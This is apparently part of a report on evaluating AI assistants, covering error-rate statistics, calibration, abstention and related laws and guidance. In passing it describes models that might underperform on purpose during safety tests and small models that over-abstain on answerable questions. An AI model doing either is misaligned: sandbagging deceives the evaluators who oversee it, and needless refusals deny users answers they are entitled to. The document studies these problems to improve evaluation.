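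An average cost can hide a few very expensive errors. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) objects that benchmarks count misspelling a command and deleting a company's database as one error each. Suppose that in 5 of its 35 errors, the assistant told customers they were covered when they weren't. The interval for the rate of that kind of error is about 0.3% to 1.7% of answers. The managers may want a separate, much lower limit for it, and they would need a larger test to show that the assistant meets that limit.

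### Using confidence to withhold more answers

If confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, the insurer can use them to lower the assistant's 5% error rate. Good calibration alone does not change that rate. Suppose the 100 attempted answers with the lowest confidence include 15 of the 35 errors. If the insurer withholds those 100 answers, the remaining 600 contain 20 errors, a rate of 3.3% with an interval of about 2.2% to 5.1%. The assistant now appears to meet the limit, but 400 questions go to staff instead of 300.

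However, the insurer chose this cutoff by looking at the test results, so the 3.3% may be too favorable. It should keep the cutoff fixed and test again on new questions that reflect what customers ask. If the true rate is 3.3%, a second test of the same size has about an 85% chance of success. It would also need far fewer questions than the 6,000 required for the original version.

### A deployed version that differs from the tested one

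If the developer updates the model a week before launch, or the insurer shortens the system prompt, the interval of 3.6% to 6.9% still applies to the tested version, but no statistical formula can extend it to the new one. A provenance record shows that the versions differ, but not whether the difference affects the results.

If the new version attempts 140 of 200 questions in a small rerun and gets 7 wrong, its error rate is again 5%, but the interval is about 2.4% to 10.0%. That would rule out a disastrous change but wouldn't establish that the rate is below 6%. The insurer learns more by giving both versions the same questions and examining the answers that differ, because then neither version gets an easier set. If the update affects many answers, the insurer needs to repeat the full test.

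### Fixing the limit before the test

After seeing an interval that ends at 6.9%, the managers might decide that 7% was acceptable all along. They might drop some "unfair" questions, or keep adding new ones until the whole interval falls below the limit. Each choice may be defensible, but together they give a weak assistant several chances to pass. If the insurer tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of exactly 6% and its own set of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single version.

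Preregistration makes such choices visible. Evaluators put their plan in a time-stamped record before they collect any data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. Set the goals and the criteria for success.
2. Choose the methods and the analysis.
3. Write the plan and preregister it.
4. Collect the data.
5. Analyze the data.
6. Draw conclusions and explain any departures from the plan.

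In the first phase, evaluators can also set the widest interval they will accept. If the insurer had required an interval no more than two percentage points wide, it would have known before testing that 700 answers were too few. Evaluators can still change the plan or explore the data, as long as they disclose that they did so.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before. The results across all 20 kinds didn't support it, but the forecasts beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. Because the hypothesis was on record, readers can tell that the favorable result for those 11 was not the main test. The preregistration was imperfect because the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release, though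 the researchers had not yet looked at the results they were predicting.

*PREP-Eval* has had little testing. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they don't show that it leads to better release decisions. They also say it takes more work than alternatives and isn't suited to very short deadlines or purely exploratory research. *PREP-Eval* doesn't give the insurer a way to choose 6%, because the acceptable rate depends on the use. A 1% error rate may be fine for sorting images but catastrophic for a self-driving car.

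### Declaring the assumptions

A plan set in advance can still depend on a false assumption. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, justify each one and have outside experts review the justifications. The paper concerns catastrophic risks, where a developer may argue that a model is safe because it failed certain test tasks. That argument depends on assuming that the developer has thought of every important route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

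Barnett and Thiergart say that if a developer can't justify these assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. By that standard, the insurer can say only that its assistant got 35 of these 700 answers wrong. To apply the result to customers, it has to assume that the test questions resemble theirs, that the grader's marks are right, that the errors are independent and that the tested version is the one on sale. It can check these assumptions with call records, human marking, an analysis of errors by policy and a provenance record, respectively.

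Some assumptions are much harder to support than others. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about deliberate misuse, where evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers. But for a model that might cause harm on its own, they see no clear way to show that evaluators have brought out its full ability, especially if it might underperform on purpose. They would halt development when the justifications are inadequate, but they don't define "adequate" precisely, so the decision would depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment. Even without that rule, outsiders could use a published list of assumptions to see which ones to challenge.

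### A checklist for judging a finished report

| Question to ask | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the evaluators record the limit, the number of questions and the analysis before testing? | Changing the standard to fit the result |
| Is the whole interval on the right side of the limit? | Mistaking a lucky sample for proof |
| Does the interval allow for groups of related questions? | Overstating how much evidence there is |
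| Did people check the grader, and did the evaluators correct for its mistakes? | Missing errors that the grader missed |
| Do the questions match real use in topic, difficulty and wording? | Applying an easy test's score to harder work |
| How many questions did the model decline, and who answers them? | Rewarding a model for attempting very little |
| Does the report count serious errors separately? | Hiding a few costly errors in an average |
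| Did the evaluators test any confidence cutoff on new questions? | Choosing a cutoff that works only on the old ones |
| Are the model, prompt, tools and filters the same as in the released product? | Relying on results for a different system |
| Does the report list its assumptions and give evidence for each? | Drawing conclusions that the tests can't support |

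## Applying one reporting rule to models trained in different ways

Two models from the same pretraining run can have very different calibration and abstention figures because their developers trained them differently afterwards. A reporting rule, whether voluntary or compulsory, has to work for both. It can easily favor one training method by accident, for example by requiring a measurement that only some developers can make.

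### Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

In pretraining, the model's loss is −ln(the probability it gave to the token that actually followed). Suppose a kind of sentence continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%. A model that gives the common continuation a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.7 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.05) = 0.93. If it gives 70% instead, the loss falls to its minimum, 0.61. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the real frequencies.

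*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a general version of this argument. It takes all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. If the two rates differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training should close the gap. A match between the rates is a weaker property than a low ECE because it covers only one cutoff. It also requires no knowledge, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over all responses has it too.

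### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. The judging test mixes valid answers and random wrong ones in equal numbers, and the model accepts an answer if its probability is above a cutoff. The two error rates are related as follows, where δ is the gap described above:

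error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model (δ = 0) misjudges 20% of the birthday claims in the test, at least 2 × 20% − 2/364, or about 39%, of the answers it writes will be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training data. For facts like these, the share that appear exactly once in that data sets an approximate minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, in which the share of items seen once estimates the chance that the next item is new. In this example, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later won't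 be in the data at all, and a calibrated model fills those gaps with plausible dates. The proof doesn't depend on models forgetting what they read only once.

The theorem doesn't explain every error. Models have often made up book and article references, even though these usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store such facts poorly. The theorem also covers only pretrained models under simplified conditions.

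The paper adds that finished models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Developers can't use this to excuse a poor ECE, because in the paper's theorem a calibrated model is one that produces responses in the same proportions as its training text. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday departs from those proportions, but it can still be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

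### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that later training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. It plots confidence against accuracy on part of the MMLU benchmark, measuring confidence by the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. The plots cover one multiple-choice test and compare the model only before and after post-training, so they can't show which step caused the change.

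### Confident errors in Tülu 3

Tülu 3, one of the open models in Moon's study of thresholds, has a public checkpoint for each stage of its training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each checkpoint 22,267 short factual questions and counted the confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their results.

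| Checkpoint after | Confident errors | Confident correct answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | about 1,450 | 4% |
| Imitation of examples | 258 | about 2,950 | 8% |
| Preference training | 621 | about 4,740 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | about 5,480 | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, but this exaggerates the change, because the model also became confident about many more correct answers. The last column gives a fairer measure, the share of confident answers that were wrong. For a calibrated model, that share should be no more than 5%. The pretrained checkpoint met that standard, but the final one was wrong about 13% of the time.

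The study's tables are inconsistent. The same pretrained model has 63 confident errors in one table and 38 in another, and post-training lowers accuracy in one table but raises it in another. But confident errors increase after post-training in every table, and two people who checked 500 of these errors confirmed 98.6% of them.

Part of the increase comes from the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested three finished models with the chat format that users get and with a plain question-and-answer prompt. Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors in the chat format and 864 with the plain prompt, compared with 63 before post-training. Across the three models, switching to the plain prompt removed 49% to 85% of the increase. These figures suggest that the format matters at least as much as the changed weights, to which Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase.

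Answer length can also distort the count of confident errors. In another series of Mistral checkpoints, the count fell from 186 to 13 after imitation training and then rose to 655 after preference training. It fell because the model had started answering in full sentences, where the choice of ordinary words was less predictable and lowered the average probability, not because the model had become more cautious.

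Tülu 3's preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let m be how much more the training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant. The pressure to widen the margin is β × σ(−βm). It is 0.5β when βm is 0 and only 0.018β when βm is 4, but it never reaches zero. Even if the model knows nothing that would favor either answer, more training keeps making it more certain of the preferred one.

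The amount of training matters as well as the method. When Huang and colleagues applied DPO to Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. With a cap on the margin, there were only 1,559 after eight passes. A reader who knew only that a developer had used preference training couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

### Three training methods on one model

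Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. One version learned by imitation, another by DPO and another by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. For questions with fixed options, the confidence signal was the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. For other questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The results are averages over seven tasks.

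| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Imitation produced by far the best calibration, but GRPO and DPO also lowered the ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The paper's summary that both methods "degraded confidence reliability" is true only of DPO's AUROC. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that imitation can repair calibration but doesn't measure how much the earlier training had damaged it. The training data covered the same seven tasks and the "Is this answer correct?" question, so the improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

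The difference would matter to anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31% in the original model, because most of its confidence figures were close to 0 or 1. After imitation training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. An insurer could use a threshold to control how many questions the retrained model sends to staff, but would have little control with the original.

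### Miscalibration that is easy to correct

A model that is poorly calibrated after post-training may still give higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a preference-trained model looked badly calibrated, but one temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. For a yes-or-no question, the adjustment divides the log odds by a fixed number. With the value they used, 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 76% and 99% becomes 86%.

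Like other kinds of recalibration, this adjustment can't improve the ranking of yes-or-no answers. It might have lowered the ECE of the GRPO version of Qwen3-4B, but it couldn't have produced the better ranking that came from imitation. In some cases, confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers as the confidence signal, the AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models and 0.51, almost random, for finished ones.

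Post-trained models also differ greatly in calibration. On a test of common-sense questions, Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.025 for GLM-4 9B and 0.295 for Gemma 3 4B. The fact that a model has been post-trained is a poor guide to its calibration, which is a good reason to measure it.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training can also change how often a model abstains. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline questions they can't answer. According to Ravikumar, training for reasoning reduced correct abstention by an average of 24% across only two pairs of models, even in subjects that the training had covered. Ravikumar also reports that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made a model more likely to try to use software tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. The likely reason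 is that the training rewarded correct numbers and did not reward declining.

In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in questions about people whose photos, voice recordings and biographies the model receives. Some questions ask about a person who is missing from the material, so the model should abstain. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answerable questions that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got right from 38.6% to 47.8%, but cut correct abstentions from 22.6% to 7.2%. Imitation training on 10,000 examples changed both figures less, to 42.7% and 20.1%. Reinforcement learning also reduced mistaken abstentions from about 18% to 2%, so the model had become more likely to answer whether or not it had the information. Oh, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the rewards they chose.

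### Rewarding abstention

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to abstain. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards were:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Question without an answer | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

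This, together with some initial imitation training, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1% on the researchers' own test. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and mistaken abstentions rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase or reduce abstention, depending on what it rewards.

However, these rewards don't teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Suppose it has no chance of guessing the answer. If the question has an answer, a guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. Even if the model can always explain what is missing from an unanswerable question, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the model estimates that the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The model learns to recognize defective questions, which is useful, but it still has an incentive to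 guess at facts it hasn't learned.

Liang and colleagues also trained a version without unanswerable questions. It would have ranked higher on an accuracy leaderboard, because its accuracy on answerable questions reached 67.5%, but it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

### Small models that abstain for the wrong reason

A high abstention rate may mean only that a model has learned to pick a particular option. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small models of the kind that run on phones, which developers often produce by distillation. In some runs, "unknown" was the right answer in 1% to 7% of the training examples. When the resulting models were given science questions that all had answers, they chose an added "Cannot be determined" option on 63% to 95% of them, compared with 14% before training. In the run with the most "unknown" examples, accuracy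 was 75% without the added option and 4% with it.

The same models scored better on the usual metrics for a social bias test, because "unknown" is the correct answer to its ambiguous questions. Their tendency to choose the extra option came from adding abstention examples or from preference training, though some very small models had it before any further training. A model distilled from Mistral-7B without the added examples chose that option only 4% of the time, so distillation alone wasn't the cause.

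### Clauses for a neutral rule

These experiments suggest that a rule should assess the released model by its results and let the developer choose the training method. Few of the papers discuss how to write such a rule, so most of the clauses below are inferences from their findings. The last column shows which parts come from a source.

| Subject | Possible clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | Report calibration for the signal that users or other software will rely on, and add token probabilities where they are available | Xie and colleagues note that some services may withhold probabilities; the clause is an inference |
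| Abstention | Accept an abstention in any wording, and publish the rule for recognizing it | Ravikumar warns that a required format would favor companies; accepting any wording is an inference |
| Training stages | Report on the released version, and include an earlier checkpoint when claiming that training improved a figure | Inference |
| Metrics used in training | Disclose any reported metric, question set or grader used in training, and test on other data | Inference from the results of Liang and colleagues and of Rath |
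| Modified copies | Whoever changes the weights and offers the new model reports new figures | Rath proposes what to report on distilled models; who reports is an inference |

### Token probabilities and closed models

A developer can see its own model's token probabilities even if customers can't, so it could comply with a reporting rule based on them. But outsiders could check the figures only for open models and for services that share the probabilities. Regulators would have to either accept unverified figures from other developers or exempt those developers, which would reward them for withholding the probabilities.

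Outsiders can collect stated percentages and measure agreement between samples for any model, but these signals aren't neutral either. A developer can train a model to state better percentages. Huang and colleagues found that finished models repeated 68% of their confident errors when sampled again, so agreement can hide overconfidence. An evaluator who tests the signal the product uses doesn't have to choose one signal for every model. If the product shows no measure of confidence, the evaluator could use a stated percentage and publish the prompt that produced it.

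### A required format for abstaining

Ravikumar's warning about a required format applies most clearly to open models. If a benchmark counts only the word "ABSTAIN" as an abstention, an open model that writes "I'm not sure anyone knows this" gets no credit for abstaining.

For open models without a formal way to abstain, Ravikumar suggests deriving abstentions afterwards from how widely the model spreads its probabilities or how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. This allows the evaluation to include more models, but the evaluator's cutoff determines how often each one abstains, so the evaluator should report the cutoff with the results.

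Some small models always abstain when given the option. An evaluator can detect this by asking the same answerable questions with and without an abstention option. If accuracy is much lower with the option, the model's abstentions on other tests may not reflect uncertainty.

### Reporting at every training stage

Xie and colleagues advise developers to monitor ECE and AUROC throughout training. If a rule required developers to publish those figures, outsiders could examine the training method itself, as they can with Tülu 3. They could ask why a developer kept a round of preference training that doubled the model's confident errors. Competitors could also learn something about training methods that companies usually keep secret.

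Figures from different training stages are hard to compare fairly. Pretrained models often need worked examples in the prompt, while finished models expect a chat format, and changing the format alone can remove at least half of the confident errors. ECE fell slightly when Xie and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, but a regulator could also mistake the Tülu 3 results for proof that reinforcement learning is harmful.

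It seems better to require figures for the released version and ask for figures from an earlier checkpoint only when the developer makes a claim about training. A company that advertises "honesty training" as the reason for fewer errors should show the error rate before that training, measured with the same questions and prompts. OpenAI published this kind of comparison for GPT-4, so it is practical even for a closed model.

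### Metrics used as training rewards

Developers should be free to train for calibration, for example by rewarding a model according to its Brier score. But once a metric has guided training, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

Abstain-R1 reports that abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 percentage points on the researchers' own test, which drew on the same collections as the training data, but by only 10.1 and 9.1 points on two benchmarks that played no part in training. One of these benchmarks had little room for improvement, since the original model already abstained on 82.3% of its questions, but the other started at only 30%. Reporting only the first result would have led readers to expect much larger gains on other benchmarks.

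A developer should disclose whether it used the metric, the questions or the grader in training. A model trained on the Brier score can still be tested on new questions, whereas one trained on the test questions may have memorized them. A model trained against a particular grader may learn what that grader tends to accept. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by using one model to grade answers during training and a different one for the final test. Developers should also disclose whether they used a metric to choose between checkpoints.

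The additional data should include cases in which the rewarded behavior is a mistake, because new questions of the same kind may not be enough. Rath's models would probably have passed another test on which "unknown" was usually correct, since their problem appeared only on questions where abstaining was always wrong.

### Who reports on a fine-tuned or distilled copy

Further training on ordinary material can change when a model abstains. Rath fine-tuned several small models on about 52,000 general instructions and their answers from a public dataset. On a science test where every question had an answer, Phi-3.5-mini chose "Cannot be determined" 3.5% of the time before this training and 20.1% afterwards. On ambiguous questions about people, Gemma-2-2B gave an answer in 6% to 10% of the cases where it had previously abstained. When Rath replaced the dataset's answers with those of a larger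 teacher model, the range was 10% to 15%.

The original developer's calibration and abstention figures don't apply to a modified copy of the model. Whoever changes the weights and offers the result should measure calibration and abstention again, since the original developer may not know the copy exists. The record for a distilled model should name the teacher, but the teacher's figures don't describe the student. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the customer knows the new data but the developer holds the weights, so the customer would need enough access to run the tests.

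Rath recommends comparing a distilled model with the same small model before distillation, and also with a version fine-tuned on the same prompts without the teacher's answers. The proposed report covers how many correct abstentions remain, whether they still fall on the same questions, whether the model follows the information it is given, its accuracy, and how often it chooses an abstention option when it shouldn't. It also includes repeated runs of the original model, because without them a developer could mistake chance variation for damage. When Rath reran the original models without further training, the share of their abstentions that turned into stereotyped answers ranged from under 1% to 27%, depending on the model.

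A full report would be a lot of work for someone who shares a fine-tuned model as a hobby. Running the same few hundred questions before and after fine-tuning would be a reasonable minimum, with fuller testing for copies that companies sell or use in important decisions. If the insurer fine-tunes Model A on its own letters to customers, the model's existing record expires because the checkpoint has changed. The insurer can put its 1,000 questions to both versions to find out whether the answers marked as doubtful are still the ones most likely to be wrong.

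## What laws and official guidance require today

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules on AI evaluation mainly to control products in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the most powerful models. These laws require developers to record or disclose some of an evaluation's provenance, but none mentions calibration or abstention. Official guidance covers statistical uncertainty and test conditions in more detail, but it is voluntary.

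### The EU AI Act

The Act's main accuracy duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing individuals' life and health insurance. An assistant that explains insurance policy terms to customers would probably not count as high-risk.

Under Article 15, providers must declare the "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, which go to the business that deploys the system. The provider chooses the metric, so it could report a Brier score or the accuracy on attempted questions, but stating "90% accuracy" would also satisfy the wording.

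Article 13 also requires the instructions to include any known circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. If a high-risk system had the insurer's results, 92.6% in English and 67% in Spanish, its provider would find it hard to justify declaring only the overall 90%.

The provider must also keep a technical file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, the testing procedures, the reasons for choosing the metrics, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". These cover several of the thirteen provenance fields, but the list does not include the number of runs, the number of prompts the evaluators tried, or who paid for the test.

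The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for areas such as hiring and credit scoring. Technical standards could still cover calibration. Once the EU formally recognizes a standard, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the Act. The standard on accuracy and robustness was still a draft in January 2026.

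Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document each model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation". The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model a shorter account of its capabilities and limitations. The Act doesn't require developers to publish either document.

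The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for the most powerful models because they may pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document their evaluation criteria, metrics and method for finding limitations.

### The EU's code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the rules on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

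A company that signs gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must contain all the evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks. The company describes how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings. It also supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describes the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had.

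The code deals with refusals indirectly, by requiring signatories to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when evaluators have brought out its full ability. In the earlier virus test, a signatory could not rely on the 30% score alone, because the version without refusals scored 70%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test as run. The appendix suggests demonstrating this with large samples, checks of statistical significance, and test questions kept out of training. External validity means the result also holds outside the test, and reproducibility means someone else could obtain it again. None of these requires the developer to compare the model's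 confidence with its accuracy. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits to consider when looking for systemic risks, but it sets no measure for it.

The full report goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. An insurer choosing between two models might therefore never see the refusal counts.

### California's SB 53

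SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model or substantially modify one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, "the results of those assessments", and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law lets them put all this in a system card. It doesn't require them to report anything about the tested version, the prompts, the number of runs or the safeguards, so the only provenance field it clearly covers is who ran the tests.

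These developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. When they remove sensitive details from a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the complete version for five years, so an investigator could see the removed details.

SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it does not cover wrong answers about insurance policies.

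### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have done much more for provenance. It required developers to keep test records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", so they would have needed to record most of the fields that describe the model and the test. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to have dropped this requirement.

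Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check claims that readers now have to take on trust, such as that the tested model was the one on sale. But if the auditor's only standard is the developer's own safety framework, and that framework doesn't mention calibration or refusals, the auditor has no reason to examine them.

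### The unpublished US testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests cover models' hacking abilities.

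CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret on 10 September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government counts refusals, tests models without safeguards or records the settings.

### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

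The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI systems, but NIST also invited comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

The draft has nine practices, in three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment from Princeton University describes several of them:

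- On uncertainty, evaluators should account for two sources of chance: the model's varying answers to the same question, and the choice of questions. The draft also warns that the analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and other conditions.
- On test conditions, evaluators should document the settings of the protocol, including the number of trials per question.
- On sharing, they should consider publishing the result for each question as well as the totals. The draft calls the release of full transcripts an emerging practice.
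- On conclusions, they should qualify their claims.

The draft has no practice devoted to abstentions or refusals. Publishing the result for each question would let readers count them if the evaluator labeled them separately from wrong answers. Readers could also calculate calibration from these results, but only if the evaluator had collected a confidence figure with each answer, which the draft doesn't ask for.

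The Princeton researchers want NIST to fill this gap. They recommend choosing benchmarks that let evaluators collect an agent's confidence, comparing that confidence with the outcomes, and reporting the results next to accuracy. They would also require repeated runs rather than leave them optional, and they ran each task five times in their own work. They think claims about a system should depend on how people will use it. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone.

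In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance asks for tests of discrimination and for results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. When the alliance tried the draft guidance on language models that recommended homes to buyers, automated scoring missed hallucinations and faulty prompts that people found by reading the raw data. The alliance also warned that a test would be impossible to repeat if a company withdrew the model used as the grader.

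The coalition's letter doesn't mention calibration or abstention, but the separate results it requests would expose problems like the insurer's confident mistakes in Spanish. It's unclear how many other commenters asked for calibration, because NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. It has continued to publish other drafts:

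- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments. Comments closed on 6 October.
- CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes draft templates for public documents about AI models and datasets. Comments closed on 16 September.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

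"SI" in the last title stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order made the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The NIST center responsible for AI 800-2, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now appears as CAISSI, so the final version of AI 800-2 could be listed under either name.

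### The international network's guide

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The AI Security Institute announced it on 23 July, after the network met in Seoul, as the network's first best-practice document (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

The guide tells evaluators to report uncertainty with standard errors, confidence intervals or something similar. It also says they should run each question several times, because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

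Its advice on test conditions is the most detailed in any of these documents. Evaluators should record the model version, the company that served the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the version of the test code. They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. If a model's output mentions that it may be being tested, the report should include this and discuss the effect on the results.

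The guide also tells evaluators to separate the questions they use to improve prompts from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests putting 70–80% of the questions in the first group and 20–30% in the second, but it says the absolute number of questions matters more. If the insurer split its 1,000 questions this way, only about 250 would count towards the score, and the margin around 90% would grow from about two points either way to almost four. The insurer avoids this by writing 100 extra practice questions.

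Under the guide, evaluators should state whether safeguards were on or off, explain the choice, and describe any attempts to bypass them. They should also check the logs for refusals, either by reading them or by using software to search for typical phrases. But the guide defines a refusal as a response caused by safeguards, and it has no term for cases where a model declines because it lacks the information to answer. An evaluator could follow the guide closely and still count both as refusals in a single figure.

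### The Canadian post on what to share

*What information should AI evaluators share?* covers all kinds of evaluation. It comes from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, and proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest disclosure goes beyond the network's guide and would cover an evaluator's ties to the developer.

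The post says that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.

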